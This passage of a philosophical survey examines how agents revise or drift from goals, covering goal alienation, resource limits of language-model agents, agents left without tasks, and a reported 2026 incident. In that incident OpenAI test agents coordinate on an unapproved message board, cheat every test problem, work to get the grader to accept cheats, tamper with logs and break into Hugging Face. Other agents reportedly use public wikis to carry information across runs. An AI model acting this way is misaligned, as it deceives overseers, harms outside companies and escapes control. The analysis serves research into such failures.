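Totschnig objects that the finality argument wrongly separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine sets out to make as many paper clips as possible. Totschnig, following Steve Petersen, asks whether a clip-shaped object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If the machine concludes that it doesn't, it will stop well before it has turned everything into clips, even though its instructions haven't changed.

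The designers could try to avoid this by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The metre, for example, is defined by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. An eighteenth-century engineer might have told a machine to keep a workshop free of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning things released. Her instruction doesn't settle whether the machine, on learning that there is no phlogiston, should conclude that its goal is meaningless or try to work out what she would have asked for if she had known about oxygen.

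Totschnig argues that a machine that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, deciding what the goal will be. That seems too strong. If the machine tries to work out what the engineer would have wanted, it is still trying to serve the purpose she gave it. But Totschnig is right that designers may be unable to predict the result, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a machine by wording its goal carefully.

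He also makes an argument that he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that it considered valid. If its builders had told it to collect apples for no good reason, it would abandon that goal.

A machine can understand what a justification is without wanting one. A robot built to collect apples could write an excellent essay on why its apples are worthless and then go back to collecting them. It could still be highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition, because it would be good at planning even if arguments about its final goals had no effect on it. Totschnig would have to show that every general intelligence cares whether its goals are valid, and his argument comes close to assuming this. Segerdahl (2022)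 questions the debate more broadly, asking whether it makes sense to look for the right human self-image to project onto future machines.

### A goal that the new model leaves out

Sometimes an agent replaces the model in which its goal is defined. This is called an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not be represented at all.

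A change in how the agent describes outcomes is a harder problem for the finality argument than the paper clip example. The agent is supposed to judge each action by its present goal, but that goal no longer assigns a value to outcomes as the agent now describes them. It needs a way to translate the goal, and it can't use the goal to choose between translations.

De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new model with the states in the old one that it most resembles. The value of a new state *s* is then

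U_new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) U_old(*o*),

where P(*o* | *s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to the old state *o*. To choose these probabilities, a program looks for the matching that lets each model best predict what happens in the other, both where the agent will be after each move and what it will see there.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four places, but then discovers that there are five. The table shows the matching the program found, with places numbered from the left. The last column applies the same matching to a different goal, standing in the second place.

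| Place in new model | Place in old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates to standing at the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the translation gives the middle of the corridor half the full score. But the goal of standing in the second of four places doesn't imply that standing in the third of five would be half as good.

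De Blanc presents this method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even for the corridor, the program reached different matchings from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

Builders could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which stay meaningful whatever the machine believes about atoms. But a machine meant to warm a room might then warm the thermometer instead, if that were easier. De Blanc also suggests that builders could translate the goal in advance for many possible models. The machine would then have to translate the goal itself only if it discovered a model that its builders had not included.

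### Dennis on values and imperfect agents

Dennis (2020), replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that machines may change their goals, but mainly because they will be imperfect reasoners. A machine's model of the world can't be perfect, so the machine might alter its utility function through an action it expected to be harmless. A machine may also satisfice, aiming for enough paper clips rather than as many as possible.

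Suppose the orchard robot will accept any plan that averages at least twelve apples a day over the season. One plan yields fifteen. Another yields thirteen and includes a software update near the end that replaces the robot's goal with map-making. A maximiser would reject the plan with the update, but a satisficer that considered it first would accept it.

The example shows that a satisficer may do little to protect its goal, but the robot did not revise its goal for a reason, since it never concluded that maps are better than apples. A machine that changes its goal by accident has not decided what its goal should be either.

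Dennis also doubts that a machine needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. A machine that serves humanity might make paper clips until there were enough, and then choose something else to make. Its highest-level utility function would never change, but many people would say that it chose its own goals. She expects Totschnig would disagree. They may disagree mostly about what "autonomous" means, since they could agree on everything the machine does.

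The difference matters more for values. Totschnig doesn't specify how a machine would represent them, so Dennis looks at how programmers already do it. One system has an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions if they violate the laws of war. Programs like this usually restrict how a machine pursues its goals, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also help it choose goals. If designers could state the right values accurately and build them in, a machine might choose its goals freely and still be safe. Designers couldn't be assured of this if the machine worked out its values for itself.

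### When a goal costs too much to keep

Another of Bostrom's exceptions applies only to agents with limited resources. If storing or processing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete it.

Suppose the orchard robot's goal includes a clause about not disturbing nesting owls. The clause takes up one of the robot's thirty notes, and the robot has to check every plan against it, which together lose it 1 apple a day. Each day, the clause has a 0.01% chance of making a difference worth 1,000 apples, so its average benefit is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 apples a day. By deleting it, the robot gains 0.9 apples a day on average, or about 330 a year. The clause would make up for the apples it loses only if the daily chance were at least 0.1%, or if disturbing an owl were as bad as losing 10,000 apples.

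The robot does this calculation with its full goal, including the owls, so by its present standards it has a good reason to change that goal. Fehige's definition of instrumentalism allows people to change their ends for the same kind of reason.

The decision is risky because the robot may be unable to reverse it. If owls later moved into the orchard and the daily chance rose to 1%, the clause would be worth 10 apples a day. But the robot would now judge the matter by its simplified goal, which gives it no reason to restore the clause. If the robot deletes a note about where the owls are, it can find them again by looking, but it can't learn by looking at owls that it used to care about them.

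The robot might avoid this by replacing the full rule with a less demanding one, a reminder to call its builders if it sees a nest. If keeping the reminder loses the robot 0.02 apples a day, and catching half of the cases that matter gains it 0.05, the net gain is 0.03 apples a day, slightly better than deleting the clause. The reminder also gives the robot a way to recover the full rule.

### Subgoals that outlive their parents

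Limited memory can also change an agent's goals without any such calculation. Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, argue that decision theory and reinforcement learning don't suit a general-purpose machine because they assume knowledge and resources that such a machine won't have. Pei Wang designed the reasoning program NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) for a machine that never has enough knowledge or resources.

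According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, NARS starts with original goals that people give it and derives further goals from them. If it wants A and believes that B tends to lead to A, it derives B as a goal. It doesn't act on B at once, because B might conflict with something more important. Instead, it counts A as evidence that B is desirable and combines this with the evidence from its other goals. The result is a score,

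*d* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5,

where *f* is the proportion of the evidence that favours B and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how much confidence the evidence justifies. NARS pursues B only if *d* is above a threshold.

Suppose an orchard robot running NARS has the goal of collecting apples and has found that docking helps. At first all its evidence favours docking, but its confidence is only 0.4, so *d* = 0.7. If the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't pursue docking yet. After the robot has derived the docking goal many times, its confidence reaches 0.9 and *d* rises to 0.95, so it heads for the dock. Although it started like the robot that docked only to get apples, it now behaves like the one that wanted to stay charged for its own sake, and it may keep docking after the last apple has gone.

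This happens because NARS doesn't permanently link a derived goal to its parent. If the orchard robot used a second note to record each goal's parent, it could store only fifteen goals instead of thirty and would have to check the links whenever it acted. A derived goal may also serve other goals or become useful again later, so a robot that dropped docking as soon as the apples ran out might have to learn it again the next day.

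Wang calls the result "goal alienation". He compares it to functional autonomy, which the psychologist Gordon Allport described in 1937, in which a motive becomes independent of its origin. For example, someone who took up football for exercise may come to want to win for its own sake. Wang thinks every truly intelligent system will develop goals like this. He grants that this makes such systems harder to control, because even a benign original goal can lead to a harmful one if the machine's beliefs are wrong. A designer could allow only subgoals that provably fit the original goals, but Wang thinks such a machine would not be intelligent. He suggests paying attention to a machine's experience as well as its original goals, since the derived goals come from both.

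His claim that alienation is inevitable seems too strong. A machine could record the parents of its most important goals and check the links now and then, even if it lacked the resources to do this for all its goals.

### Revision and drift

The robot that still goes to its dock has a new goal in practice, but its goal drifted without the robot deciding that docking was worth doing for its own sake. An agent revises a goal when it changes the goal because of something it takes to be a reason, as the robot did when it deleted the clause about owls.

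Herd and colleagues describe two kinds of drift. In motivation drift, an agent comes to value something new, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, its goal stays the same but its concepts change. Someone who wants to protect pets may come to think of cows as pets and start protecting them too. They treat an agent's deliberate editing of its own motivation separately. Such an edit can be unwise, as when an agent rewires itself to feel permanent success.

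The finding that chimpanzees took account of discredited evidence suggests a test for telling revision from drift. A machine that gave up a goal because of some evidence should reconsider when that evidence turns out to be false, whereas a machine whose goal merely drifted has no such evidence to reconsider. But a limited agent might fail this test even after a good revision if it had no room to store its reasons. Researchers have measured drift in language-model agents, though a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether an agent revised its goal or drifted from it.

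The finality argument gives an agent a reason to prevent drift as well as to refuse deliberate changes, but prevention uses resources. Suppose the orchard robot collects 15 apples a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of drifting to a goal that brings in none. A daily check prevents this but reduces the day's harvest by 2 apples. With 1,000 days of work ahead, the robot should run the check, because checking saves thousands of apples. In roughly its last 140 days, the check loses more apples than it saves, and a rational robot would accept the risk of drift. So a limited agent that keeps its goal as the argument predicts may still knowingly leave that goal unprotected at times.

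Drift can even protect what an agent cares about. Herd and colleagues use the example of a Christian who helps the poor because of her faith. If she loses her faith but has come to value helping people for its own sake, she will go on helping them. If she valued it only as a means of following God's word, she would have no reason to continue. Designers who fix a machine's final goal in code and prevent its subgoals from gaining value of their own may therefore make the machine more vulnerable to changes in its beliefs.

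### Whether a machine's goals are its own

On another view, a machine can't give itself a final goal, because any goal it sets serves a human purpose. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of a program that monitors a person's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help. It may decide what counts as a warning sign, but it does so to serve its designers' goal of getting people help. Popa accepts that a machine may set its own goals, but she counts them as subgoals of the goals people designed it to achieve. Animals differ because they have goals, such as survival and reproduction, that nobody designed. If the program fails, its designers are responsible, and perhaps also the doctors who approved it for the patient.

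*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts human needs, which are biological, with the "needs" of AI agents, which developers will define. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces values to the work that organisms must do to keep themselves alive, and concludes that AI systems, which have no such drive, don't value survival or growth at the expense of others. But as Bostrom points out, a machine could try to survive simply because it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

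Popa's view is convincing about responsibility, because a company shouldn't escape blame for a harmful machine by pointing out that the machine chose its own subgoals. It is less convincing about what a machine is pursuing. When the robot keeps returning to its dock in an empty orchard, it serves none of its builders' purposes. Popa could say that it is malfunctioning, which is true by the builders' standards, but anyone who wants to predict where it will go next needs to know that it now heads for the dock.

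People don't choose all their values either, so the origin of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. But a woman whose parents taught her to value honesty can ask whether they were right, and change her mind if she finds that they weren't. The docking robot has a goal that nobody gave it, but it can't question that goal any more than it could question the one about the apples.

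## Language-model agents as limited reasoners

The docking robot is imaginary, but many real agents now pursue goals for hours at a time. Most of them are built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes what to do next. Other software carries out that step, for example by running code or opening a web page, and the model reads the result in the next round.

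Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary software process, which executes a program. The agent puts together a course of action after it receives the goal, so nobody has to list the possible courses in advance. Its tools, permissions and computing power still limit what it can do.

### What limits these agents

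A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. All the information an agent has about its current task must fit there or in notes it can look up. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, cite evaluations in which models could handle much less context than their developers claimed, and in which agents did worse as the context grew very long. They also cite a test whose runs can include fifteen user messages, more than 150 tool calls (requests to other programs) and 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Agents succeeded on at most half of the easy tasks and fewer than a tenth of the hardest ones.

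More storage doesn't necessarily help, because an agent with enough notes may still fail to notice that something it has just read contradicts one of them. The orchard robot would have the same problem with a thousand notes instead of thirty if it never compared them.

Reasoning also uses tokens, which take time and money to produce. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which is the computation it uses, from its external budget, which is the money, time or storage space its actions commit. Foster lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of agents in practice. An operating system can cap a program's resource use, but it cannot represent the value of the program's goal. The six long-running agents in the *OpenLife* experiment (2026) found almost no way to earn money, so they depended on an outside allowance.

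Time is an odd limit for a language model because the model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from what it reads. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They gave three agents 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to research projects, and told them to work for a full period of between 75 seconds and 60 hours. A timer hidden from the agents recorded how long they took.

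| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

With a typical miss of 2.86×, an agent asked to work for an hour might stop after 21 minutes or continue for nearly three hours. With a miss of 1.18×, it would stop after about 51 or 71 minutes. Sol and Astra ran in the same software, so the gap between them shows how much a limit can change from one OpenAI model to a later one. But Fable, a recent model from Anthropic, did worse than either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed the software that some of the models ran in, the choice of model still mattered far more than the choice of software.

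The agents depended heavily on outside information about time. When the researchers removed the time cues from the record of a finished run and asked the agents how long the run had taken, Sol's typical error grew fivefold, Astra's 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold.

### Whether agents think where it pays

Fable mostly took as long as a task needed, regardless of how long the user asked it to work. Asking for more time had much more effect when the task was open-ended, such as improving a program that could always be a little better. Ignoring the requested time disobeys the instruction, but it makes some sense if the value of computation is what matters, because extra time on a finished exam question is unlikely to change the answer. Astra kept closer to the requested time, but it did not always spend that time working. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 included an explicit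 pause after the agent appeared to have finished.

To use resources well, an agent also has to judge whether a task is worth continuing. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They first let each model work without a budget. Then they replayed the record up to each step, told the model how much it had used, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it needed. The model could also answer that the task was impossible.

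For runs that succeeded, they scored each range by

score = 1 − (width of the range / amount really needed),

with a score of zero if the range missed the true amount or was wider than that amount. If a model needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6 and a range of 500 to 900 scored nothing.

On every kind of task, every model underestimated how much it still needed more often than it overestimated. On runs that were going to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they typically predicted failure only in the last fifth of the budget. The models that completed the most tasks were not reliably the best at estimating. In the web searches, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 76%, but its ranges contained the true amount only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71% of the time, and its ranges contained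 the true amount 37% of the time.

Even late warnings can be useful. A rule that stopped a run when the model rated it impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and half of them fail. If the rule saves 40% of the money spent on failures and loses three successes, it saves $20, so it is worth using only if each success is worth less than about $6.67.

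The researchers supplied the stopping rule. Upreti and colleagues point to a wider pattern in which a model has some information about its own reliability but does not use it to choose what to do. This information may be easy to draw out. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on examples, its accuracy at judging whether a task was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the amount was harder. Even after further training, the model's ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

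The agents in AgentTime usually overestimated how long a task would take them, while those in BAGEN underestimated how many tokens they still needed. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the agents estimated minutes in AgentTime but mostly tokens in BAGEN, so it is too early to say that agents are generally optimistic. Either kind of error would make it hard for an agent to budget without help.

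Agents can also waste effort by running the same long procedure on easy and hard questions. Upreti and colleagues treat this as a failure of control. A well-designed agent would spend little effort on easy questions, just as a chess player with only one legal move plays it without further thought.

### How deep a goal an agent can reach

These tests show what particular agents do with their resources. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a limited agent by what it can achieve instead. Their agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as reaching the hedge, then the gap, then a tree. Some goals offer alternatives, so that completing either of two sequences is enough. The agent is "bounded" if, for every goal with at most *n* steps,

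P(success of the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

The number *n* is the maximum goal depth, and δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a tree 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, an agent that meets the definition has to reach it at least 60% of the time. The definition does not include time, memory or the effort of thinking, or assume that the agent has a utility function or consistent preferences.

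Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out from them how its environment behaves. The observer gives the agent goals that force it to bet on an outcome. Suppose the orchard robot skids on wet grass 30% of the time. An investigator asks it to cross wet grass 50 times and skid either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and to show by its first move which result it is aiming for. A perfect agent will aim for "more than *k*" when *k* is 14 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 15 or more. The investigator can conclude from this switch that the robot skids about 15 times in 50, without having seen it cross any grass.

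An imperfect agent will sometimes bet wrongly, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability of a result, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the skidding robot with δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.68 if the robot can handle only two-step goals, which makes the estimate useless. The error is at most 0.10 if it can handle 50-step goals, and at most 0.03 if it can handle 500-step goals. The ability to handle longer goals can also make up for unreliability. With 500 steps and δ = 0.9, which requires the robot to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.09.

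Richens and colleagues show, however, that an agent that cares only about the result of its next move could choose perfectly without an observer being able to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices. An agent needs a model of the world when its goals have several steps, which fits the earlier finding that planning is what makes subgoals useful.

The method was tested on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the definition. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

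The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change. None of these conditions holds for a language-model agent working on the internet. Richens and colleagues add that a model of the environment can be implicit in an agent's choices without the agent using it to plan. Because the agent receives each goal from outside, the theorem doesn't show which goals the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

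### What agents do without a task

A language-model agent can get its goals from an instruction, from dispositions it acquired in training, or from subgoals it forms while working on a task. Researchers have tried to observe the trained dispositions by running agents without a task.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents, three times each. Each agent was told that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator. Each run had ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note to read at the start of the next.

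Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, such as predicting what it would do next and checking whether it did. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. One o3 agent read up on how ants find food, invented a search method in which simulated ants also leave trails that repel others, and wrote a program to test it. The agent had no way to run the program, but found four bugs in it by reasoning through the code.

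The o3 agent's stated objective was to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", which echoes the system's earlier description of it as an agent designed for continuous exploration. The instructions also told every agent that it must choose what to explore. The agent seems to choose a goal and derive subgoals from it, but its instructions may have suggested that goal. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that even a vague instruction constrains an agent's goals, and that an agent with "no task" may only have a very vague one.

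The models' consistency is also less striking because Szeider used settings that left little randomness in their output, so three runs of the same model were likely to resemble one another. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, because xAI's Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each run even with its randomness setting at zero. Still, three runs per model are too few to establish what a model will usually do.

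Agents did much less in a larger experiment, reported in *Read and Ignore*. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of files from imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. The files contained problems for an agent to find, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Each of the 2,400 runs could last up to 50 turns. In three quarters of the runs, the agent received an open instruction, such as "Do what you want." In the rest, it had to write a short summary of the files.

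| | Open instruction | Summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Read the service's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced a file or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

When the instruction was open-ended, 80.3% of the runs reached the turn or time limit before the agent had written anything. The agents spent 27.3% of all their turns rereading files. An agent with a poor memory may need to reread a file, but nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, so much of the rereading may have had no value. When the agents were asked to write a summary, half of them wrote it without reading the records.

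Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a somewhat clearer instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing. It made almost no difference to the nine models they could test in the same form as before, which worked on one of the problems in only 3.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older model in this part of the experiment, worked on one in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. Most of the ten models were small or fairly old, so the results probably understate how much current agents would do with the same instruction.

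The results differ from Szeider's partly because the studies counted different things as activity. An agent that spent ten cycles philosophizing about its own existence counted as productive in Szeider's experiment, but Kozachek and Srivastava would have counted it as idle unless it wrote a file or set itself a task. Szeider's agents could also write to an operator for advice. One Gemini agent began by asking about its purpose, and the operator told it to generate its own goals. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had no way to ask, although in 32.4% of the open runs they wrote that they needed an instruction.

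Design matters over longer periods too. The six agents in *OpenLife* started little work on their own at first, but after the designers changed how the agents operated, most of their output was self-directed. Their writing also became easier to tell apart over time. They ran on four different models, which would explain a constant difference between most of them but not a growing one. What an agent does without a task therefore seems to depend on its training, the exact wording of its instructions, the software around it and what has happened to it so far.

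### Whether training works like instinct

A language model's trained dispositions are somewhat like instincts. Training puts them in place before a run begins, and the wording of an instruction can trigger them.

Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models that produced the most in one setting tended to produce the most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). A few agents kept going after their task was done. When the researchers asked for one summary, a DeepSeek agent wrote it and stopped within three turns, while a Llama agent kept rewriting it for all fifty turns.

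Other dispositions were less stable. The number of files a model read in the nearly empty folder correlated only weakly (0.19) with the number of records it read in the public services. The folder was a poor test because it held only two files worth reading. But the amount that individual models produced also changed between the settings, by up to 21.6 percentage points in both directions. As Lehrman warned about animals, a behaviour that is consistent in one respect may not have the other properties people associate with instinct.

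The dispute between Gehlen and James applies almost unchanged to the idle agents. They may have had too little guidance to prefer any action, or they may have had conflicting dispositions, such as to be useful and to leave other people's records alone. In just 0.8% of the open runs, the agents said that the files should stay as they were, which counts slightly against the second explanation. But in 51.7%, they wrote no file and mentioned neither this reason nor the need for an instruction, so what they wrote helps only a little in choosing between the explanations.

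The comparison with instinct is limited in two ways. First, instructions affect these agents unusually strongly. One sentence raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7% to 86.0%, and a sentence seems unlikely to change an animal's instinctive behavior that much. Second, a disposition to follow instructions may itself be the closest thing these models have to a drive, in which case removing the task removes what the drive acts on.

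The second difference is in how experience corrects behaviour. A hungry rat keeps receiving signals from its body and can learn that a food now makes it ill. A language model receives rewards during training, but usually not while it works for a user. It can adapt to what it reads during a run, but it no longer receives the training signal that shaped its dispositions and could correct them if they stopped serving their purpose. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 turned to projects because their training favours completing tasks. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment comparing versions of a model with different training.

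### Subgoals that nobody assigned

Agents with a task can also acquire goals that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

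About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days working together to get the program that marked their answers to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

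The investigators inferred that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, each goal led to the next. The agents had to succeed in the test, a cheat would do that if the scorer accepted it, and to get it accepted they wanted to know how the scorer judged answers. Only the first goal came from OpenAI, whose public statement refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's technical report records that agents had already found unexpected ways to communicate in May, so the message board was not an isolated improvisation.

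Many of the agents had also mistakenly been given impossible tasks. An agent that recognised this early could have reported it and stopped. The models in BAGEN were poor at recognising failure, and if these agents were similar, they would have kept looking for ways to raise their score. Attacking the scorer could then have seemed the only useful step left. This may be how the subgoal arose, though the BAGEN results come from other models and much more ordinary tasks.

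On one reading, the agents were pursuing goals they had formed themselves. They worked towards the same result for days, changed methods when one failed, and divided up the work, as Abel and Ho's definition of a goal would lead an observer to expect. This reading does not require that their final goals changed. Under the finality argument, an agent can adopt any subgoal that serves the goal it already has, and everything the investigators describe could have served a high score. A reader commenting on one investigator's post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gave a simple version of this view, saying that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so.

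On the other reading, the behaviour only looks goal-directed. A model trained on many successful attempts at hard problems might keep producing the kind of step that usually comes next in such an attempt. The board could have kept the agents moving in one direction, because they could read in each message what others were working on. Ants and slime moulds can settle on a course through this kind of feedback without any part of the group representing the result. The agents' own explanations don't establish which reading is correct, especially as the investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined.

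The first reading seems more likely for the subgoals. Feedback explains why many agents might repeat an action, but it explains less well why they looked for new ways to solve the same problem after the old ones stopped working. There is much weaker evidence that the agents came to value information about the scorer for its own sake, as the docking robot came to value docking.

A version of Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats could separate these possibilities. Researchers could let agents begin investigating a simulated scorer, then tell some of them that the test was over and their scores would not count. Agents that sought the information only to raise their scores should stop. If the agents told this kept investigating, either the investigation had become a habit or they still had the subgoal of getting the information after it stopped serving the original goal. To distinguish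 the two, researchers could block the usual route to the information. An agent acting from habit would probably repeat the blocked step, while one that still had the subgoal would look for another route.

Other agents seem to have formed subgoals about their own limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents probably from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end, and public wikis to pass information from one run to another. Apparently nobody had asked them to do either. Both would help an agent that has no clock and loses its context when a run ends, whatever its task.
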